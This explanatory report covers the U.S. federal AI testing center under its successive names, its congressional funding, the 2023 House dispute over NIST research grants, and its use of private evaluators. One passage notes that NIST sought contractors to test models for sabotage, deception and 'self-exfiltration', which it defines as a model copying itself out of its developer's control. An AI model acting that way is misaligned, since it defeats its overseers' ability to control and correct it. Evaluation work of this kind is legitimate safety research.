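# Congress, Funding for Federal AI Safety Work, and the Use of Private Firms for Oversight

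## What is the federal AI testing center, and how does Congress fund it?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the U.S. government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence models. It is a small office, allocated about $10 million a year, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. It was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Since December 2023, members of Congress have worried that the office has too little money for its task, and that outside organizations or the companies that build AI systems will end up judging them instead. The center does less than its successive names suggest, and its funding reaches it indirectly.

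### A measurement agency takes on AI

NIST keeps the national standards of measurement. Its scientists develop ways to measure things consistently with those standards and make sure American standards are compatible with other countries' standards. Manufacturers rely on this work for calibration and quality control. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a budget hearing, traces these duties to federal statute. NIST also helps industries agree on technical standards, but it is not a regulator.

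The Biden administration announced AISI in autumn 2023, around the time of the president's executive order on AI, according to the reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. NIST, a measurement agency, was a sensible home for it because so little about AI could be measured at the time. If a developer claims that a new model gives no real help to someone building a weapon and a critic disagrees, they need an agreed test to settle the dispute, and NIST specializes in devising such tests. The agency had also published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and its lack of regulatory power probably made companies more willing to give its staff access to unreleased models.

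The center is only part of NIST's AI work. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) placed it beside the Information Technology Laboratory, a much older division with its own AI program. So any sum for "AI at NIST" is larger than the sum for the center.

### What the center does, and what it cannot do

The center's official mandate, published on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) of capabilities that might threaten national security. Under the mandate, these tests focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Staff also assess foreign systems,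 including for backdoors, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

The center's access to a model depends on whether the developer has released its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs private, so the center can examine their models closely before release only if they agree. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first such agreements in August 2024, according to the *US AI Safety Institute* page. The center needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. NIST's list of the center's output includes evaluations of several open-weight Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and then GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released that June. The list also includes joint tests with the British government's AI institute and an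 agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. Another item is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the nonprofit OpenMined. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party share work, but the laboratory does not pay its partner.

The rest of the output is voluntary guidance. In a recent example, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invites comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

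Companies can release AI models without the center's approval, and the center has no power to veto a release. It "plays a role" in the administration's framework for testing frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI oversight with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, whereas AI companies share details of their models voluntarily. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

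The car agency writes standards, tests products, and enforces the rules. For AI these jobs are separate, though people arguing about the center often treat them as one. Writing a standard means describing how to test or secure a system. Testing means applying a method to a particular model and reporting the results. Enforcement means making a company act on those results, through a fine, a recall, or a block on sales. The center writes guidance and tests models, but it doesn't enforce anything. A bigger budget would pay for more and better tests, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to act on a bad result.

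Supporters of the center may value different parts of its work. At a House hearing in early 2026, covered by MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, praised its model evaluations as essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". On this view, the center tests models and the agencies that already oversee particular industries handle enforcement. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that the center was important but wanted it to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. The two positions are compatible in principle, but they would lead to quite different hiring, because testing frontier models takes expensive specialists and a lot of computing power, while drafting standards takes much less of either.

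### Three names in three years

The center was originally the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which, according to MeriTalk, "aimed to lead U.S. efforts on AI safety and trust". The Trump administration kept the office but dropped "safety" from its name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of the announcement that kept "safety" in the title and left the office's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced the final name, CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline.

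The office's priorities changed between administrations, although Obernolte thought it had "many of the same functions" under both, and it continued to test models. The focus areas that NIST presented in March 2026 were the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Someone reading that list in 2023 would have recognized secure deployment but might have been surprised by most of the others.

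The center received its third name after President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gives the new term the same statutory definition as the old one, so the center's field did not change (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Its task list barely changed either. The parts of the 2025 list reproduced by SSTI, an organization that follows technology policy, match the current web page almost word for word, except that the page uses "SI" instead of "AI" and doesn't mention the Information Technology Laboratory. A more important practical change was that the center's officials began reporting informally to a White House office that autumn.

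The order applies only to the executive branch, not to statutes. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that Congress will not adopt the new term in general use. Bills and budget papers from before the order use CAISI, while the center's website now mostly uses CAISSI. Both names refer to the same office.

### The path of the money

A federal agency needs an appropriation, which is a law that lets it spend a given sum in a given fiscal year (FY). The fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so FY2026 began in October 2025. NIST's money comes from the annual Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, which also funds the FBI, the federal prisons, NASA and the weather service. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) puts the bill's FY2026 total at $82.6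 billion. The center's $10 million is about a hundredth of one percent of that, so it can easily go unnoticed, which can help or hurt the center.

The process starts with the President's budget request. Each agency sends Congress a justification of what it wants and why. In its FY2027 justification, NIST asked for a larger CAISI while proposing to cut its total budget by more than half. CAISI's money comes from the Scientific and Technical Research and Services account, which pays for NIST's laboratories. NIST has two other accounts, one for manufacturing programs and one for buildings.

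Congress does not have to follow the administration's budget request. For FY2026 the administration wanted to cut $150 million from NIST's research and standards work, but Congress rejected the cut in the final bill and gave NIST $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. That total makes NIST look somewhat better funded than it was. The House Science Committee paper shows the laboratory account rising from $857.2 million in FY2025 to $1,249.2 million in FY2026, but $405.3 million of that was for one-time projects chosen by members of Congress, and without them the account shrank slightly.

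After the request, the House and Senate appropriations committees each write a CJS bill. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, from the budget tracker fedbudgetguy, gives the dates for FY2026. The Senate committee approved its bill on 17 July 2025 by 19 votes to 10, and the House committee approved its own on 10 September by 34 to 28. The fiscal year began before a CJS bill had become law, and the government went through a record shutdown. Negotiators released a compromise bill on 5 January 2026. The House passed it on 8 January by 397 to 28, the Senate passed it on 15 January by 82 to 15, and the President signed it on 23 January, nearly four months into the fiscal year.

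When no spending bill is ready, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous funding level, usually for weeks or months. For FY2025 it lasted the whole year, and most CJS accounts received their FY2024 amounts again (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An established program can operate on a repeated budget, but an office in its second year is left with only its start-up budget. Agencies also ordinarily may not use a continuing resolution to begin new activities.

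### Report language, ceilings and floors

The law sets an amount for each NIST account but does not mention the center. The center's share appears in the accompanying explanatory statement, which is the subject of section 4 of the U.S. Congress' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* act. Such instructions are called report language. They are not statute, and agencies follow them mostly because they know the same committees will write next year's bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) states that agencies "shall follow the directions set forth in this bill and this report", and that if they show too little respect for this arrangement, the committee may move its instructions into the law and take away the agencies' freedom to shift money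 around.

The committee also expects at least 30 days' notice before an agency shifts money to rename or reorganize an office, or to contract out work that federal employees now do. This is a modest safeguard against privatizing the center's work without the committee's knowledge, but it does not prohibit privatization.

The exact wording of a spending instruction also matters, and lawmakers tend to set minimums for the things they want done. The Senate's FY2026 bill sets both a maximum and a minimum in one paragraph about another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration. The agency may spend an amount "not to exceed" $350,000 on one category of armored vehicles, so it can comply by buying none. It must spend "not less than" $16.4 million on enforcing trade duties against China.

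Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the FY2026 statement as giving NIST's AI work as a whole "no less than $55,000,000" and the center "up to $10,000,000". NIST could meet both instructions by spending $55 million on AI in its older laboratories and nothing on the center. If NIST's director decided that the center needed $20 million, the agency would have to go back to the committees or find another source. The wording therefore limits the center's growth and guarantees it no money. This need not reflect hostility, since appropriators also write "up to" when they want to leave an agency some room. The statement does offer some protection, because agencies may not reduce any activity it lists without the committees' approval, but it is hard to say what would count as a reduction from "up to $10,000,000".

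### Why an authorization matters

An appropriation provides money for a year. An authorization is a law that creates a body or program and gives it duties. It may limit future funding but provides no money itself. A statute sets out NIST's duties, but no such law covers the center, so a secretary of commerce could remake AISI by announcement, and a later secretary could presumably merge the center into another part of NIST after notifying the committees.

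The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program that helps small manufacturers, shows that a statute gives a program some protection but doesn't prevent an administration from proposing to end it. Congress created the program in a 1988 trade act. The FY2026 explanatory statement specified $175 million for it and barred NIST from reducing the number of its local centers. A few months later, the administration requested no money for the program for FY2027 and proposed to shut it down. The program's supporters can still point to a law, a settled purpose and a separate line in the budget tables, where everyone can see a cut, whereas the AI center's opponents would only have to change one phrase in an explanatory statement to remove its funding.

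Obernolte argued for authorizing the center in the interest of continuity, calling it "unhealthy" for every new administration to set up a brand-new agency, and Kratsios supported putting the center into law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft bill that followed in June, devotes a section to the center.

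## Why did House members object in 2023 to paying outside groups for AI safety research?

On 14 December 2023, about six weeks after the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They had learned that NIST planned to pay two outside organizations for AI safety research, and found no sign that anyone else had been able to apply. They also doubted that much AI safety research was good enough to deserve federal money. They accepted that NIST would fund some outside work but objected to how it seemed to be choosing the recipients.

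### What the six members wrote

The signers were the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the full committee and on two of its subcommittees. Chairman Frank Lucas of Oklahoma and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, led the letter, according to a press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, signed for the research subcommittee. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, who later drafted a bill to put the center into law, signed for the subcommittee on investigations.

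The committee learned of the planned grants early, according to dates that Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, gave Politico for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023). On 2 November, one day after the administration announced the institute, NIST personnel told committee staff that the agency intended to make research grants to two outside groups. NIST officials did not mention the grants at a public listening session about the institute on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The members sent their letter three days after that briefing.

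Their first complaint was about procedure. *Lawmakers Push NIST for Transparency in AI Research Funding* (Riotta, 2023) quotes them as having found "no notice of funding opportunity, announced competition, or public posting". The paid work nonetheless appeared to have gone to two groups already. They contrasted this with how NIST was recruiting for a consortium attached to the institute. NIST had published instructions for any organization that wanted to join by signing an unpaid CRADA, and was accepting letters of interest until 15 January 2024.

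Their second complaint was about the research itself. The members wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from answering expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and even its definitions. They added that some outside groups "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". They warned that good tests of AI trustworthiness could take years to develop and urged NIST not to rush.

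Some of the members' objections were fair, given how little about AI anyone could measure in 2023. The point about peer review is weaker, because researchers in every branch of machine learning routinely post results without waiting for a journal. The warning about years of development was perhaps too pessimistic. The institute and its British counterpart released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. But one early evaluation falls far short of the mature set of tests the members had in mind.

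The members wanted NIST to award the money openly, hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and brief the committee on the process and the use of the funds. They did not ask NIST to stop paying outside organizations for research.

### RAND, and the shortage of money

In their letter, the members referred to "outside organizations" without naming the two groups. They mentioned the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its work for the federal government, only in a footnote, citing a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Nothing in the letter indicated that RAND was at the center of a dispute.

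Politico reported that RAND was one of the two intended recipients, citing an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, both anonymous. The technology company had an interest in how the government tests AI. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny RAND's involvement, RAND did not answer questions about a partnership, and NIST would not say whether its staff had named RAND to the committee. A named congressional spokesperson was the source for the two planned grants, but not for RAND's part in them.

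The RAND connection mattered partly because RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many worry about catastrophes caused by AI. Critics thought these worries lacked evidence and distracted regulators from harms already happening. Senior RAND staff had also given extensive input on the executive order that created much of NIST's new AI work. If NIST paid RAND to do some of that work without a competition, it would look bad even if RAND was the best candidate. The policy professional told Politico that the committee cared about measurement science and that people focused on existential risk had no benchmarks.

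Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* covered the letter's concerns about transparency and scientific quality and did not mention RAND. WIRED's *America's Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch* tied the letter to NIST's lack of money and to the role of private companies. That connection is plausible, since an agency that can't afford its own experts has to rely on outside ones. But the passages that the signers chose for their press release are about procedure and quality and do not discuss NIST's budget. The budget and procedural problems are also separate, because a well-funded agency can still award grants without a competition, and a fair competition may not make an underfunded agency any less dependent on the winner.

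The dispute over RAND continued after the letter, but it moved far from the question of how NIST awards research money. In September 2024 Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to ask what part RAND had played in drafting the executive order. Cruz alleged that RAND had personal and financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused it of supporting government censorship of social media. He asked for a list of every federal grant or contract related to AI or misinformation that RAND had received since January 2021.

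### What happened to the two awards

In response, a NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process to support cooperative research opportunities" and that "no determinations have been made." This is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account of the November briefing, unless NIST had changed its mind or its staff had described a preference as a plan. Either way, the agency had now publicly linked the awards to a competitive process, which was most of what the members wanted.

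It is unclear whether NIST ever made the two awards. A budget cut may have prevented them. In written answers to the same committee after a May 2024 hearing, NIST (2024) reported that Congress had cut its research budget by $33 million for fiscal year 2024, after adjusting for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. NIST proposed to take $12.3 million of this from grants and similar awards, mainly ones it had not yet made, which would have included any AI safety grant still under discussion. But NIST also tried to protect subjects that Congress had marked as priorities, including emerging technologies, so the cut does not prove that NIST dropped the AI awards.

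The same answers explain why outside researchers lose money first. Congress passed the budget so late in the fiscal year that NIST had to cut grants, contracts and travel to which it had not yet legally committed funds, rather than payroll. An agency that relies on grantees for expertise can therefore lose it in a single year of budget cuts. NIST cancelled the tenth year of funding, worth $3.8 million, for a forensic science center led by Iowa State University, while stressing that it had no complaint about the center's work.

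### Grants, contracts and CRADAs

The legal differences between contracts, grants, cooperative agreements, and CRADAs help explain the members' complaint. Federal law requires agencies to use a contract when buying something for the government's own use, and a grant when supporting work for a public purpose. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which agency staff take a substantial part in the work. A CRADA comes from a separate law on sharing technology between federal laboratories and outsiders.

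| | Grant | Contract | CRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner receives | Money to pursue a public purpose | Payment for goods or services that the agency needs | Staff time, equipment or facilities, but no federal money |
| Competition | Normal, after a public notice; agencies can justify exceptions | Full and open by default, with exceptions set out in law | No general requirement, though a laboratory can invite all comers |
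| Disclosure | The award is public, and researchers usually publish | Notices and awards are usually public; the agency can restrict the results | The parties can keep some results confidential for up to five years |
| Control | The recipient runs the project within an approved plan | The agency specifies the work and can reject it | The parties divide the work by agreement |

Vaughan called the 2023 awards "research grants", whereas NIST's spokesperson used the vaguer phrase "cooperative research opportunities". The distinction matters because a company that loses a contract competition can usually protest to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, but a rejected grant applicant usually cannot. Public notice is therefore more important for a grant, since it may be the only way a rival learns that the money exists. An agency can sometimes lawfully award a grant without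 a competition, but doing so was likely to cause trouble in a field as small and divided as AI safety, where choosing a grantee also meant taking a side in an argument about which risks to measure.

Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) avoid the question of financial favoritism because partners receive no federal payment. But those partners need some other reason to take part, such as seeing government methods early or helping to shape them. The companies whose products the government wants to test often have the most to gain from this.

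### The work that only federal employees may do

Even with an open competition, NIST would still have had to determine which tasks it could give to outsiders. The main rule is in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, which defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. This includes decisions that use government authority or require value judgments on the government's behalf. It does not normally include gathering information for officials or advising them.

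Other rules added their own versions. Most of them copied either the FAIR Act or a circular from the White House budget office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, in *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*, tried to settle on the FAIR Act's wording. This document, known as Policy Letter 11-01, drew more than 30,000 public comments, nearly all of them copies of one form letter against excessive outsourcing. It sorts sensitive work into several categories:

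- **Inherently governmental** work, such as setting agency policy, awarding contracts and selecting the recipients of grants. Contractors may not do it.
- Work **closely associated** with it, such as helping officials to develop a policy. Contractors may do this, but the agency must first consider using its own employees and must watch the contractors closely.
- **Critical** functions, which an agency needs in order to control its own mission. Contractors may do some of this work as long as the agency keeps enough trained employees to understand and supervise it.

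The office also told agencies to judge work activity by activity, because a single project can contain tasks of every kind.

The center might hire a firm to test how much a new model could help a computer hacker. The firm gives the model 100 hacking tasks, finds that it completes 40, and writes a report. A contractor may do this work because it is information gathering. But if the firm also decides that 40 is an acceptable score, and federal agencies buy the model because of that decision, a federal employee should have made the decision instead, because it is a choice between real alternatives on the government's behalf and it affects the public.

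In an intermediate case, the firm only recommends that officials accept the score. Its work is then probably "closely associated" with a government decision, and somebody at the center has to be able to disagree with the recommendation. The center could also limit the firm's discretion in advance. For example, a federal official might decide that any score above 50 needs further review, let the firm apply that rule, and keep the final approval.

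The person who runs a test makes many of the judgments that determine its result, such as how many attempts the model gets at each task, which software tools it can use, and how much effort goes into drawing out its best performance. Different choices might raise a score from 40 to 60. An official who receives the score without understanding these choices still has the formal power to decide, but is mostly relying on the contractor's judgment. The requirement to keep enough expertise in-house addresses this problem, but it is the hardest requirement for a small center to meet. Hiring a contractor costs less than building a team, but the center still needs some of the same experts to check the contractor's work.

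The rule also applies only to the government's own functions, so a developer that pays a private firm to test its model has not outsourced any federal work. The center has no power to block releases, so it cannot hand that power over. The issue would become more serious if the law attached consequences to a private firm's verdict, as it could under proposals for licensed verifiers.

The purchasing rules around this definition have been changing. On 15 August 2025 the FAR Council, which oversees the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), released a new version of Part 7, which covers inherently governmental functions, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24 and 44*. This is part of the most comprehensive rewrite of the regulation in more than 40 years. Agencies have been adopting the new text as authorized departures from the old one while formal rulemaking continues,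 as George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) explains. The council cannot amend a statute, so the FAIR Act's definition stands.

### What the center has bought since the letter

The center's purchases have mostly followed the pattern the six members asked for, though as contracts instead of grants. In March 2025, NIST published a notice (NIST, 2025) seeking firms that could help it test how well AI models write software and carry out AI research. The contractors would design tasks and scoring methods, and measure how long human experts took on the same tasks. The abilities NIST wanted to test included sabotage, deception and "self-exfiltration", meaning a model copying itself out of its developer's control. NIST was doing market research and did not promise a contract. It gave firms ten days to reply and wanted previous experience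 of assessing frontier models, which must have ruled out most of the usual federal contractors.

NIST went further when it bought chemical and biological tests, publishing the requirement, the process and the names of the winners, in contrast to the process House members had objected to in their 2023 letter. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced the requirement in April 2025, promised "full and open competition", and directed bidders to a public website for documents and answers to questions. In August NIST chose five organizations: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Their agreements had a total ceiling of $3 million and ran for one year, with options for four more.

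The ceiling overstates the spending, because agreements of this type only set terms for orders the agency may place later. By December 2025 NIST had committed $331,800 to SecureBio, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. A separate order went to Analygence for tasks that test the hacking abilities of frontier models. HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, lists a maximum value of $2,095,338 for that order, with about $814,000 committed. NIST limited bidding on it to small businesses and received two bids. The two commitments total about $1.1 million, equivalent to roughly a ninth of the center's annual allocation.

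In each case the contractor builds the test and the center can still make the judgment itself. It can also do so with the companies it began seeking in early 2026 to host newly released open-weight models. According to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, the vendors would supply computing quickly and reliably, and NIST did not want them to retain data from the tests. The center's CRADA with OpenMined has a narrower technical purpose. According to ExecutiveGov, the partners are working on ways to evaluate a system when its owner can't share the model or the evaluator can't share the test questions.

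Under a February 2025 agreement, Scale AI, a private company, became the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf, FedScoop reported. The two would jointly develop tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could have Scale AI test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. Neither party published a dollar figure for the agreement.

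Scale AI argued that without outside testers, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive and probably still too small to meet demand. This argument is reasonable, especially for small developers that the institute would never have had time to test. But the terms let developers keep bad results from the government, so the officials who helped write the test may see mostly good scores. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with the companies it would be grading, because its main business is supplying training data for AI. The announcement named fairly harmless test subjects, and the more sensitive chemical, biological and hacking tests went through the contracts described above.

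Testing agreements with the developers themselves work differently, in that the company supplies the model and government staff evaluate it. In May 2026 the center announced more of these agreements, which cover evaluations before and after release as well as joint research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris Fall, the center's director, said that such collaborations "help us scale our work in the public interest".

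The largest documented award went to an organization outside the center. On 22 December 2025 NIST announced a $20 million investment in two AI centers with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. One is for manufacturing and the other is for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE operates both, with help from NIST's experts, industry and universities (MITRE, 2025). Much of their work aims to get companies to adopt AI, but NIST also expects them to develop technology evaluations and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI, which is close to the work of the center itself. In August 2026 NIST gave the MITRE centers two of its projects for the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to scientific research.

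The award was worth twice what the center receives in a year, and NIST said it would draw on existing resources. NIST could evidently find substantial money for outside AI work while its own testing office stayed small. NIST presented the award as an expansion of its existing collaboration with MITRE and did not mention a competition. Five days earlier, Lofgren and Stevens (2025), two of the 2023 signers, had defended another NIST award, to a semiconductor research institute, and praised the two-phase competition behind it as "methodical, fair, and competitive".

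## How much money has been requested and approved?

Congress allowed the center up to $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $27 million. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a final spending law for the year, so the center was operating on stopgap funding at roughly its previous level.

People often quote different kinds of sums when they discuss the center's budget. The $27 million is only the administration's request. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year through FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Only an appropriation provides money, and an agency might not use all of it in the same year. Budget papers record spending mainly as obligations, which are binding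 commitments to pay, such as signed contracts.

Most of the NIST totals in the table come from the agency's budget office. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a March briefing, lists the enacted budgets from FY2024 onward. A dash marks a missing figure, not a zero.

| Fiscal year | | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | NIST | – | – | – | $1,460.0 million |
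| | Center | – | – | – | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | NIST | – | – | – | $1,156.9 million |
| | Center | Share of a $47.7 million increase for AI | – | – | Up to $10 million, repeated from 2024 |
| 2026 | NIST | $831.9 million | $1.28 billion | $1.6 billion | $1,847.1 million |
| | Center | Not mentioned in the May 2025 outline | – | – | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | NIST | $853.9 million | $1,299.8 million | $1.1 billion | Stopgap until 11 December |
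| | Center | $27 million | No sum in the bill's NIST section | No sum in the committee's summary | Stopgap at about the 2026 rate |

### The $47.7 million request

In May 2025, while Congress was working on FY2026 funding, about two dozen organizations asked Senate appropriators to fund in full a $47.7 million request made for FY2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published their letter. The figure came from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), from the Biden administration. The groups used it because it was the last detailed request available. The Trump administration had not yet produced a detailed budget for NIST, and the outline it released two weeks before the letter gave the agency a single line and did not mention AI.

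The $47.7 million was an increase for AI research, standards and testing in NIST's laboratory account, and NIST could have spent it on work outside the center. Comparing it with the center's $10 million therefore exaggerates how much the center missed out on. Anthropic, whose models the center tests, was one of the signers. This may show that the company welcomed scrutiny, or just that developers find free government testing useful.

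Congress did not provide the increase. The FY2024 explanatory statement let NIST use up to $10 million to set up and run the AI Safety Institute, and the full-year continuing resolution of March 2025 extended that arrangement through September. Appropriators therefore made no separate decision about the center for FY2025.

NIST had to take the original $10 million from a laboratory account that Congress had just cut, so from the start, funding the center left less money for other NIST laboratories.

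### Congress protects NIST in FY2026

For FY2026, the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million. According to MeriTalk, it complained that NIST had funded awards for curricula promoting a "radical climate agenda". Neither chamber's appropriators accepted the cut. The House committee approved $1.28 billion for the agency (Friedman, *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill*, 2025), and the Senate committee approved $1.6 billion (Friedman, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*, 2025).

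The final law gave NIST $1,847.1 million, more than either committee had proposed, most likely because negotiators kept the projects that members of both chambers had requested. These earmarks, which direct money to named projects outside NIST, came to $663.2 million, more than a third of the total. The table here lists them in a separate row, which changes the comparison considerably. Its figures are in millions of dollars and come from the March briefing and from the June edition of Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

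| | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

NIST's total funding rose by about $690 million, or 60 percent, between FY2025 and FY2026. Earmarks account for nearly all of the increase, and building repairs for another $40 million, while the laboratories lost $13 million. The administration had requested a $150 million cut to the laboratories, but Congress restored about $137 million of it.

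AI funding fared better than funding for most of the laboratories. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million for AI in FY2026, up from $51 million in FY2025 and just above the $55 million minimum Congress had set. The cap on the center's funding stayed at $10 million, so most of the growth was available only to the older AI programs.

Appropriators did not explain why they left the center's figure unchanged, but there are some plausible reasons. The administration's FY2026 outline had not mentioned the center, and outside groups had asked for more AI money in general, so the committees had no prominent request for a specific larger sum. Committees also tend to start from last year's text. And the center, which tests AI models, lacks the kind of local beneficiaries that the parts of NIST's budget Congress defended most firmly have. Small manufacturers all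 over the country use the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, and every earmark has a sponsor in Congress.

A flat budget also loses value as costs rise. NIST added about 1.7 percent to its AI line to cover rising costs in FY2027. At that rate, $10 million loses about $170,000 of its value in a year, roughly the salary of one senior scientist at the center.

### What the FY2027 request would buy

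For FY2027, the administration proposed to more than double the center's funding while cutting NIST as a whole by 54 percent. NIST put the center's existing base at $11 million, slightly above the $10 million ceiling in the FY2026 statement, and requested another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal's June briefing gives a total of $28 million, probably because it includes an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work in the center's increase. The House Science Committee counts that adjustment separately and arrives at $27 million.

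The requested increase for AI is also easier to see in the new budget request. The committee notes that earlier requests divided the laboratory account into three broad activities. The new one divides it into seven programs and lists AI on its own line within one of them. That line still combines the center's funding with funding for NIST's other AI work.

NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems to assess their capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values." These purposes overlap, and the second could cover anything from a technical report on a Chinese model to an argument about political bias.

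The money would pay for 34 new positions, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, mostly with salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. NIST assumed that hiring would take time, so it budgeted for the equivalent of only 25 full-time workers in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost about $5.1 million.

The center would spend slightly more than that on outsiders. NIST's breakdown of the increase includes about $3 million for research and development contracts, $2.1 million for other services from outside the government and $0.8 million for grants. Once all 34 people were in place for a full year, pay and benefits would rise to roughly $6.8 million, more than the outside spending. But a bigger public center would still buy more from private evaluators, so funding the center and relying on outside firms are not entirely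 separate choices.

NIST told Congress that it expected to publish eight rapid evaluation reports on frontier models in FY2027 with the $16 million increase, and four without it. From FY2029 onward, it expected to publish twelve a year with the increase and five without it. The number of reports is a weak guide to the center's value because it excludes guidance, test development and unpublished work for other agencies. A quick check of a minor model also counts the same as a long study of a dangerous one.

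Outside groups again asked for more money in April 2026, this time without naming a sum. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged House appropriators to raise the budgets of both NIST and the center above FY2026 levels. The signers included think tanks, safety groups and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group.

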